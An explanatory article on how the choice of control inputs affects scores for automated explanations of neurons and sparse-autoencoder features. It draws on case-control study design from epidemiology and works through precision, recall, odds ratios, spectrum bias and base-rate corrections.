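# How the choice of baseline inputs shapes conclusions about what a neuron encodes

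## Neuron explanations and the inputs they are scored on

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many thousands of numbers for each token in a series of layers. A neuron is a place in a layer that holds one of these numbers, called the neuron's activation on that token. Many neurons have activations near zero on most text and high activations on some. When the activation is high, researchers say that the neuron activates, or fires. An explanation of a neuron is a short description of the inputs that make it fire, such as "days of the week".

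Checking an explanation requires comparing inputs on which the neuron fires, here called cases, with other inputs, called baseline inputs or controls. The same explanation can score well against one set of controls and badly against another. Attribution methods like integrated gradients use "baseline" differently, for a reference input, such as an all-black image, from which they measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output.

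A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to explain. To get around this, researchers also try to explain the features of a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the design. An encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero number. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, which researchers hope stands for one concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with up to 131,000 features on one of its models, with only a few dozen active at a time. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen,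 Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for neurons, SAE features and any other single number computed from the input, since scoring an explanation is much the same problem for all of them.

### The explain-and-score procedure

People cannot label hundreds of thousands of units by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label them, and its procedure is still the usual one.

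Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record every unit's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens.

Next, a language model called the explainer receives some excerpts on which the unit fired and writes a sentence or two about what they share. In the original version it saw the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation printed beside every token. Paulo and colleagues instead showed the explainer 40 examples and compared ways of picking them. Explanations from the strongest activations alone came out concise and specific but missed much of what weakly activated the unit, while examples from the whole range sometimes led to explanations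 too vague to be useful. The explainer prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is typical of current practice: it announces text on which a feature "activates strongly" and asks for the common pattern. So the explainer sees silent tokens inside activating excerpts, but normally no excerpt on which the unit stays silent throughout. It has little to tell it where the pattern stops. (OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did the work, reported that scores rose when GPT-4 also proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation in light of the activations on them.)

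A second model, the scorer, then uses only the explanation to predict where the unit will fire in a new set of excerpts. The last step compares these predictions with the recorded activations. The new excerpts should not overlap with the ones the explainer was given, or an explanation can score well by describing the particular examples it came from.

Bills and colleagues ran this procedure on the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which was a small model even at the time. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

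Controls come in with the new excerpts, and how they come in depends on what the scorer has to predict. Three methods are common.

In **simulation**, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts an activation level for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations over all tokens together. Tokens that don't activate the neuron therefore serve as a kind of control. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability* that excerpts drawn only at random would seldom contain an activation. The usual test set therefore mixes the most strongly activating excerpts with random ones, which is called top-and-random sampling. The published GPT-2 scores used five excerpts of each kind per neuron.

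**Detection** is a less demanding task, in which the scorer reads a whole excerpt and judges whether the unit fires anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues presented excerpts in shuffled groups of five. In their prompt's worked example, the explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. One excerpt mentions a Patriots tight end, and another mentions the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The controls are whole excerpts in which the unit doesn't fire, usually picked at random from the corpus.

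**Fuzzing** also works on single tokens. The scorer sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. Wrong items can take more than one form. A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes marking the wrong tokens in excerpts where the feature fires. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their explanations, marks random tokens in excerpts where the feature doesn't fire. If such an excerpt is unrelated to the explanation, the scorer can reject the marked tokens on topic alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the placement of the marks can also reveal the answer.

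Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which is a large part of why both caught on. The tests still use few inputs. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each feature on four active and four inactive contexts. The stored Neuronpedia runs that Chen examined have twenty activating examples and five controls, while Paulo and colleagues used a hundred of each. *DECODE* (2026) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both draw non-activating examples at random, but the second adds up to 50 harder ones, on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Random selection is the default, and it tends to make the test easy.

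### Scores from a two-by-two table

All the possible results of testing a yes-or-no prediction fit in a table with four cells. We will use one invented example throughout. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 text contexts, 100 of which activate a neuron, and a proposed explanation is true of 90 of those 100 and of 9,999 of the other 999,900.

| | Unit active | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present (explanation fits) | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
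| Concept absent (explanation does not fit) | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

There are 90 true positives, 9,999 false positives, 10 false negatives and 989,901 true negatives. The usual scores are all calculated from these four numbers.

| Score | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of activating inputs that fit the explanation | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
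| Precision | Share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit | 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.009 |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-activating inputs that fit the explanation | 9,999 / 999,900 = 0.01 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and of one minus the false-positive rate | (0.90 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.945 |
| AUROC | Chance that a randomly chosen case ranks above a randomly chosen control, with ties counted as half | 0.945 |
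| Correlation | Pearson correlation between prediction and activation | ≈ 0.089 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is designed for graded predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, ranks excerpts by the scorer's log odds of "yes" over "no" and measures how often a case outranks a control. Guessing gives 0.5. When the prediction is only yes or no, as in the example, a case outranks a control if the explanation fits the case and not the control, which happens with probability 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The two tie with probability 0.108, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.945. For yes-or-no predictions, AUROC always equals balanced accuracy.

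Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In simulation, the numbers are graded activations at single tokens. When the prediction and the activation are each yes or no, the correlation is (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)), where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four cells of the two-by-two table, read from left to right and top to bottom.

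The example's balanced accuracy of 0.945 and its precision of below one per cent are both correct. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one column of the table, and balanced accuracy gives the two columns equal weight regardless of their size. Precision is calculated across the top row, where one per cent of a very large group far outnumbers ninety per cent of a very small one. The explanation is fairly good for showing that the neuron tends to respond to a larger share of text with the concept than of text without it, but not for treating the neuron's inactivity as a sign that the concept is absent, because the neuron is inactive in more than 99 of every 100 contexts where the concept occurs.

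Oikarinen and colleagues note that some papers treat the explanation as predicting the unit, as this report does, and others treat the unit as a detector of the concept. Precision under one convention is recall under the other, so readers should also check which convention a paper uses.

### Firing on X and firing only on X

To say that a neuron encodes X is to make two claims, that it activates on every input containing X and that it activates on no other inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as asserting both. In the table, the 9,999 false positives are inputs that contain X but don't activate the neuron. They count against the first claim, and precision measures how well that claim holds. The 10 false negatives are inputs that activate the neuron without containing X. They count against the second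 claim, which recall measures.

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall, since the feature fires only on that word, but it is too broad because the feature is inactive on most occurrences of "stop". The feature does fire on all text that matches "'stop' after 'don't'", but that explanation is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". Overly broad explanations were a concern from the start. In their contribution notes, Bills and colleagues credit a team member, Leo, with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice the problem.

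The investigator's starting point determines which of the two claims needs controls. If she starts from the concept and collects or writes texts about X, she has only the top row of the table. She can test whether the neuron fires on X, but a neuron that fires on every text would also pass. To test the claim that it fires *only* on X, she also needs texts without X.

Automated pipelines mostly start with activating inputs instead, so they have the left-hand column. These inputs can test the claim that a neuron fires only on X, since an activating input without X refutes it, but they can't test whether the neuron fires on X in general. The explanation "text containing words" would fit all 100 cases in the example and get a recall of 1. Showing that this explanation is too broad requires inputs that fit it but don't activate the neuron.

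Even the claim "fires only on X" needs a representative sample of the activating inputs, which the strongest activations do not provide. A well-known SAE feature, the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", was named from its top examples. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name on the grounds that most of the time the feature activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

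Huang and colleagues tested the two claims separately, on 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To test "fires on X", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each into a sentence. To test "fires only on X", they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. These explanations were among the best-scoring in the release, so a high simulation score evidently did not guarantee that either claim was true. However, precision was measured on sentences written for the test and could be quite different on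 ordinary text.

For rare units, a plain random sample of the corpus is unlikely to fill in all four cells, so it does not remove the need to choose controls. In the invented example, 200 contexts drawn at random have about a 98% chance of containing no activating context. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, at about 0.01% of tokens. An explanation that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score on such a random sample, because the scorer can answer "does not fire" every time and be right. Researchers therefore collect activating inputs deliberately, far in excess of their share of the corpus, and choose the non-activating ones separately.

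## Case-control sampling applied to neuron explanations

Epidemiologists have the same problem with rare diseases. To learn whether smoking is associated with lung cancer, they could follow a large group of people, called a cohort, and compare how often smokers and non-smokers develop it. But if a disease affects one person in 10,000, nearly everyone they follow will never get it. In a case-control study, investigators instead collect people who have the disease (the cases) and a separate sample of people who don't (the controls), then compare what fraction of each group had the suspected exposure.

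In *Case-Control Studies*, Breslow traces the design back to at least 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men with pulmonary consumption to those of men with other diseases. Three reports on smoking and lung cancer, including a landmark study by Doll and Hill, drew wide attention to it in 1950. A very small study can be enough to detect a strong association. In 1971, Herbst and colleagues investigated an outbreak of vaginal cancer in young women with only eight cases and 32 controls. Seven of the eight cases' mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy, while none of the controls' mothers had a history of taking oestrogen.

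*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) describes the case-control design as an efficient way to sample a cohort. In theory, every case-control study has an underlying cohort, even if nobody has a list of its members, and the study should lead to the same conclusion as a study of the whole cohort.

### The three principles and their counterparts

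The terms carry over to neuron explanations as follows.

| Epidemiology | Scoring an explanation |
|---|---|
| Disease (the outcome) | The unit activates |
| Exposure | The concept is present, so the explanation fits |
| Study base | The source population, usually the corpus |
| Case | An activating input |
| Control | An input from the same corpus, normally one that does not activate the unit |
| Measuring exposure | A scorer or human judges whether the explanation fits |

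The concept is the exposure because the content of a text determines the activation, even though researchers usually find the activations first.

Wacholder and colleagues set out three principles for choosing controls. The **study base** principle is that cases and controls should represent the same base, meaning the people who would have entered the study as cases if they had fallen ill. The cases should be everyone in the base with the disease, or a random sample of them, and the controls should reflect how common the exposure is in the base. The simplest way to choose such controls is to draw them at random from the base. For a neuron, this means taking controls from the corpus that supplied the cases. It also means taking cases from the whole range of activations, so a test on only the strongest ones breaks the principle however its controls are chosen.

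**Deconfounding** means preventing other factors from distorting the comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on French text. The explanation "mentions of Paris" will fit more of its cases than its controls because French text mentions Paris more often, even though mentions of Paris in English don't affect the neuron. Researchers who have recorded the language can adjust for it in the analysis. Otherwise, they can reduce its variation, such as by matching French controls to French cases.

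Under the principle of **comparable accuracy**, errors in measuring the exposure should be as common among controls as among cases, unless the analysis can correct for them. Wacholder and colleagues give an invented example in which 800 of 1,000 cases and 400 of 1,000 controls were exposed. The odds of exposure are 800 to 200 among cases and 400 to 600 among controls, so the odds ratio is 6. If the study misclassifies 20% of the exposed cases and 20% of the unexposed cases, the odds ratio falls to 3.2. If it also misclassifies controls at the same rate, the odds ratio falls to 2.7. They acknowledge that equal accuracy can therefore increase the bias, but they keep the principle because it guards against a positive finding that arises only from better information about one group than the other.

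In explanation scoring, accuracy differs between cases and controls when something other than the concept reveals which excerpts are cases, as the placement of marks can in fuzzing. It would also differ if people labelled the cases and a cheaper model labelled the controls.

A fourth principle, efficiency, limits how far investigators can pursue the other three with the time and money they have. *Selection of controls in case-control studies. III. Design options* (1992) discusses the difficulty of meeting all three in a single study. *Modern sources of controls in case-control studies* (2025) extends the framework to electronic health records, insurance claims, public online data and social media. Like a text corpus, these sources are very large and mostly exist for reasons unrelated to the study.

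### Why the odds ratio survives and precision does not

In the running example, the odds that the explanation fits a case are 90 to 10, or 9. The odds that it fits a silent context are 9,999 to 989,901, or 1 to 99. The odds ratio in the population is 9 × 99 = 891, while precision is 0.89%.

Suppose a researcher takes all 100 cases and draws 100 controls at random from the silent contexts. On average, the explanation fits one of the controls. The table shows the expected counts for this sample and for two larger ones.

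| Sample | Active, fits | Silent, fits | Active, does not fit | Silent, does not fit | Odds ratio | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 989,901 | 891 | 0.89% |
| 100 cases, 100 controls | 90 | 1 | 10 | 99 | 891 | 98.9% |
| 100 cases, 1,000 controls | 90 | 10 | 10 | 990 | 891 | 90.0% |
| 100 cases, 10,000 controls | 90 | 100 | 10 | 9,900 | 891 | 47.4% |

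The odds ratio is the same in every row, but precision depends on how many controls the researcher decided to take. To see why, let *f*₁ be the fraction of activating contexts that enter the sample and *f*₀ the fraction of silent ones. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the population counts in the order of the table's columns, the expected counts in the sample are *f*₁*a*, *f*₀*b*, *f*₁*c* and *f*₀*d*. The odds ratio is then

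(*f*₁*a* × *f*₀*d*) / (*f*₀*b* × *f*₁*c*) = *ad* / *bc*

Both fractions cancel. For precision they don't:

*f*₁*a* / (*f*₁*a* + *f*₀*b*) = *a* / (*a* + (*f*₀/*f*₁)*b*)

This equals the population value, *a* / (*a* + *b*), only if *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the same. In the sample of 100 and 100, *f*₁ is 1 and *f*₀ is about 0.0001, so all 90 true positives remain and the 9,999 false positives fall to one. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change, because each uses counts from only one of the two groups. Correlation, which uses all four counts, rises from 0.089 in the population to 0.89 in the sample.

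The proof assumes that *f*₀ is the same for silent contexts with the concept as for those without it. If the concept affects a context's chance of becoming a control, the fractions no longer cancel, and the result is selection bias.

According to Breslow, Cornfield used Bayes' theorem to prove the general result in 1951. Critics had objected that comparing the past exposures of sick and healthy people gave no information about disease rates. Cornfield showed that the odds ratio for exposure between cases and controls equals the odds ratio for disease between exposed and unexposed people. When the disease is rare, this ratio is also close to the relative risk, which is the disease rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. In the running example, the relative risk is 883, even though precision is below 1%.

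Labelling errors can greatly change the odds ratio, even when they are equally common in both groups. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters who judged whether a concept was present in an image. In the running example, a single rater with that error rate would reduce the expected odds ratio from 891 to about 24. Most of the reduction comes from the controls, because only 1% of them contain the concept but the rater would report it in almost 14%.

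### Recovering precision from a sample

A researcher who knows the sampling fractions can correct for them by weighting each sampled input by one divided by its chance of selection. Breslow credits this approach to Horvitz and Thompson, who developed it for surveys in 1952. With 100 controls sampled from 999,900 silent contexts, each control has a weight of 9,999. All the cases are in the sample, so each has a weight of 1. The corrected precision is 90 / (90 + 9,999 × 1) = 0.0089, which is the population value.

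The other method starts from the base rate, the share of the source population that activates the unit. If *π* is the base rate,

precision = (recall × *π*) / (recall × *π* + false-positive rate × (1 − *π*))

With a recall of 0.90, a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a base rate of 0.0001, this also gives 0.0089. Both methods use the same information, since anyone who knows the base rate and the size of the population can work out the sampling fractions.

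Doll and Hill made a correction of this kind in 1952. Their sample alone gave no death rates, but government records showed that about 937,000 men aged 45 to 64 lived in Greater London and that 1,474 of them died of lung cancer each year. Doll and Hill divided the men among smoking levels in the proportions found in the controls, and the deaths in the proportions found in the cases. They then estimated yearly death rates of 0.14 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.95 per 1,000 for men who smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day.

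Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested the weighting on data where they already knew the answer. Of 1,295 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, 289 had one. A blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 892 patients, of whom 30% had a clot. The researchers drew 100 samples, each with all 289 patients who had clots and 289 of those who didn't. On average, 178 of these controls had an abnormal test, so an unweighted calculation would have given 60% instead of 30%. With a weight of 3.48 on each control, the median estimate across the samples was 30%.

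However, their samples contained many false positives. In the running example, a sample of 100 controls has about a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the corrected precision is 100%. It is 0.89% with one false positive and 0.45% with two. The formula gives the correct number of false positives on average, but a count of zero stays zero whatever the weight. With 10,000 controls, the corrected precision would usually fall between 0.7% and 1.1%.

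Labelling 10,000 controls for every explanation is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that having three people label a whole image dataset for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600. They reduce this cost with importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and corrects for this with weights. Each input gets a weight of *p*/*q*, where *p* is its chance of selection in a uniform random draw and *q* is its chance under their scheme. They favour images for which both the activation and a cheap model's prediction about the concept are far from average. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset equally well. Favouring images by activation alone saved fewer labels, but still did much better than uniform sampling.

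The same idea would help with precision. In the running example, a researcher could use a small model to find silent contexts that seem to fit the explanation, sample those heavily, and give them smaller weights. She would also have to sample some of the remaining contexts, in case the small model missed the concept there.

### Sampling by concept instead

Some methods start from the concept and collect or generate inputs that contain it. They correspond to a cohort study, in which investigators start with exposed and unexposed people and count how many in each group fall ill. These methods estimate precision directly, whereas sampling by activation estimates recall directly.

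Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 contexts at random from those with the concept and 10,000 from those without. On average, about 89 of the first group and 0.1 of the second activate the neuron. The sample gives the correct precision, 0.89%. But 99.9% of its activations come from contexts with the concept, while the true recall is 90%. This sampling distorts recall as case-control sampling distorted precision, and it also leaves the odds ratio unaffected. Weights can correct recall too, but the sample will usually contain no activations without the concept to weight, since only 0.1 are expected.

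With 100 contexts of each kind, the researcher would expect fewer than one activation in total. For the same reason, epidemiologists seldom use cohorts to study rare diseases.

Several of the methods that Oikarinen and colleagues survey generate their inputs from the concept. One reports precision, and others report the mean activation difference, which is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both measures favour explanations that are too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'" for a neuron that also fires after "won't".

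Unlike the members of an ordinary cohort, generated inputs also don't come from the population under study. Testing a neuron on them therefore gives the probability that it fires on the kind of sentences the generator writes. Base-rate weights can't convert this probability into precision on the corpus, because the generated sentences weren't sampled from the corpus.

### Where networks differ from patients

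Apart from rounding, a network always produces the same activation for the same context. Epidemiologists speak of the risk of disease because two people with the same recorded history can have different outcomes. For a neuron, "the probability of firing given the concept" is the share of contexts containing the concept that activate it. Each of the 9,999 contexts that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron differs from the 90 that do in some way that a complete explanation would cover, so false positives can help improve the explanation.

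Much of the modern theory of case-control studies deals with changes over time, as people enter and leave the population or fall ill partway through. That part of the theory doesn't apply to a fixed set of texts.

The population is also much easier to count than in an ordinary case-control study, where nobody may know how many people the controls represent. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies II. Types of Controls* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992) notes that investigators can extrapolate to absolute risks from controls drawn from the general population, but need further assumptions to do so from hospital patients. Interpretability researchers already have the unit's activations for the whole corpus, so they know the base rate and the sampling fractions exactly. This makes their design a nested case-control study, like the one on blood clots. They have little excuse for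 reporting an uncorrected precision, at least when the claim is about the corpus.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, call on epidemiologists to abandon the design when they work with existing databases. A similar objection applies to some neuron explanations. If a simple program can check the explanation, as it can for "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", a researcher can fill in all four cells for the entire corpus and has no reason to sample. But most explanations need a person or a language model to judge each context. Sampling is still worthwhile for these, but for a different reason, because activations are easy to collect and concept labels are not. Breslow notes that epidemiologists also value nested designs for collecting expensive data on exposures.

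The studies also differ in purpose. Epidemiologists mostly want to know whether an exposure causes a disease, whereas an explanation often works more like a diagnostic test, since its user reads a text and predicts whether the unit fires. Recall is then what doctors call sensitivity, one minus the false-positive rate is specificity, and precision is the positive predictive value. Biesheuvel and colleagues point out that the associations in diagnostic research are purely descriptive, whereas confounding is a concern for research into causes. "Mentions of Paris" may predict the French neuron reasonably well in a particular corpus, which is enough for someone who needs only a prediction, but it is still wrong as an account of what the neuron responds to. Claims that a neuron *encodes* a concept are usually claims about what it responds to, so they need the deconfounding principle as well. Researchers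 can also edit a mention of Paris out of a text and run the network again. This changes the exposure and leaves the rest alone, which epidemiologists mostly can't do.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

Studies of diagnostic tests often recruit people with a confirmed disease through one route and healthy people through another. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005) call this a two-gate design in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, had little choice but to use one to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because so few of the children had a hearing impairment.

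Such a design has a problem that base-rate correction doesn't solve. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, argued that many tests had looked promising at first and later proved worthless partly because the studies had included too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. It is easy to detect severe disease and to rule out disease in perfectly healthy people, so sensitivity and specificity look better than they would among ordinary patients. This is called spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

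*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study tests the general population and reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first study's figures imply that 78% of those who test positive are infected, and the second study's figures imply 50%. Both calculations use the correct base rate, but the first is still wrong for this doctor if the general-population figures hold in the practice.

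Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, produced the effect deliberately with real data. Using 856 blood samples from a population study of COVID-19, they compared several antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well each sample neutralised the virus. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate values and recalculated the results. Sensitivity rose by almost 10 percentage points for one commercial test, 9 for their own test, and about 7 and 2 for the other two main tests. Specificity changed much less. The new figures closely resembled those the manufacturers had published.

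A neuron's activations are also graded, and a test on only the strongest ones leaves out the intermediate values. If the 10 cases that the explanation misses in the running example are the 10 weakest, a test on the 90 strongest will give a recall of 1. Weighting the controls does not change this, so the only remedy is to include weaker activations among the cases.

Whether random silent contexts are suitable controls depends on the claim being tested. Unlike the healthy volunteers in a medical study, they are a fair sample of the silent part of the corpus, so they give an unbiased false-positive rate for a claim about the whole corpus, even though most of them have nothing to do with the explanation. They are too easy a test when the claim is about a narrower set of texts. A researcher who wants to know whether a neuron separates threats from other angry messages needs to know how often the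 explanation fits silent angry messages, and a random sample of the corpus will contain few of them.

The medical evidence on how much two-gate designs inflate accuracy is mixed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold compared with cohort designs. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. But when the more recent *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* left out four studies that had recruited separate control groups, overall accuracy barely changed. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, the diagnostic odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls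 had other diseases, the reverse of what spectrum bias would produce. These were different studies of different AI systems, so the controls may not be the reason. Still, no standard correction would turn a score from an easy comparison into a realistic one.

Rutjes and colleagues consider easy comparisons useful early in a test's development, but recommend that participants in later studies resemble the population in which doctors will use it. The same order makes sense for neuron explanations. Researchers can drop an explanation after a few dozen labels if it doesn't distinguish the neuron's strongest activations from random text, and save the more laborious labelling of weak activations and difficult controls for explanations that pass.

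## Random inputs as controls

Most automated pipelines draw their controls at random from the corpus and discard any that activate the unit. The main attraction is that this takes little effort. A unit that activates on one in 10,000 contexts has a 99% chance of being silent on all of 100 random ones, so researchers can use much the same controls for thousands of units without knowing what any of them might encode. *DECODE*, a system for finding faulty explanations, calculated three scores for each of three explanations of 16,384 features, or about 147,000 in all, which is too many for anyone to pick the controls by hand.

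Random controls are also a fair sample of the inputs in the corpus that don't activate the neuron. Because they are drawn independently of the explanation, a researcher can't pick controls that make it look better or worse.

Few random contexts come close to the concept. For a neuron explained as "days of the week", the most informative controls are contexts that mention a day but don't activate the neuron. A random draw supplies mostly recipes, match reports and computer code, which the scorer can reject on topic alone. It could reject them just as easily if the explanation were "words to do with time". DECODE treats its scores as a test of whether an explanation is specific enough to separate activating from non-activating text, but with random controls the explanation only has to be specific enough to exclude text on unrelated topics.

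### Broad explanations score almost as well as narrow ones

In every row of the table, 100 of 1,000,000 contexts activate the neuron, and the explanation fits 90 of those 100. The rows differ in how many silent contexts the explanation also fits. The last row is the running example.

| Silent contexts that fit | Precision | Correlation | Balanced accuracy | False positives expected in 100 random controls |
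|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.9500 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 47% | 0.65 | 0.9499 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.27 | 0.9495 | 0.1 |
| 9,999 | 0.89% | 0.089 | 0.9450 | 1 |

Precision falls by a factor of 100 from the first row to the last, while balanced accuracy falls by half a percentage point. A researcher with 100 random controls would usually see no false positives in any of the first three cases, and often none in the last.

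Correlation separates the four explanations well, but only when it covers the whole corpus. Suppose a researcher uses top-and-random sampling instead, with 25 of the strongest activations, all of which fit the explanation, and 25 random contexts. In the running example, there is a 78% chance that none of the random contexts fits. The predictions then match the activations on all 50 inputs, and the correlation is a perfect 1 instead of 0.089. (Bills and colleagues scored single tokens, so the silent tokens in their top excerpts gave them some controls on the right topic, which this calculation leaves out.)

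### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, examines which scores have this weakness. It begins with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets, and a dataset of six images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One of the scores it compares is intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

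| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet". Of the three metrics, only IoU scores the correct explanation, "pet", above the others.

The example also depends on its controls, since the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are all animals. If the three controls were drawn at random from a photo collection in which 1% of the pictures without pets showed some other animal, the chance that none of the three showed an animal would be 97%. In that case, "animal" would score 1 on all three measures.

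To make the same comparison on real units, Oikarinen and colleagues make a narrower and a broader version of each correct explanation by editing the labels that record which inputs contain the concept. The **missing-labels test** removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The **extra-labels test** adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many as before, which imitates one that is too broad. A useful score should be lower with the edited labels than with the correct ones. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

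They ran the tests in eight settings, with image and language models. The table gives the average success rates for ten of the 18 measures. Three of these have not come up before. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages.

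| Score | Detects missing labels | Detects extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
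| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

Correlation almost always detects an explanation that is too broad when all inputs count equally, but it misses about 40% of such explanations with top-and-random sampling. In the version tested, half of the 50 inputs came from the strongest 0.2% of activations and half from a random draw. The paper explains that sampling strong activations so heavily makes correlation behave more like recall, which uses no controls.

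Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to the rarity of the concept. They simulated ideal neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present, and varied how often it was present. When the concept was present in 10% of inputs, every score in the table except recall detected the extra labels in more than 90% of simulations. When it was present in one input in 10,000, the base rate of the running example, correlation over all inputs still detected them every time. Top-and-random correlation detected them in 0.1% of simulations, and AUROC and balanced accuracy never did.

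Let *γ* be the share of inputs that contain the concept. Doubling the labels leaves recall at 1 but turns a share *γ* of all inputs into false positives. The false-positive rate rises from 0 to *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so balanced accuracy falls by *γ*/(2(1 − *γ*)). This drop is 0.056 when *γ* is 0.1, but only 0.00005 when *γ* is 0.0001. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 however rare the concept is, because it depends on the ratio of false positives to true positives.

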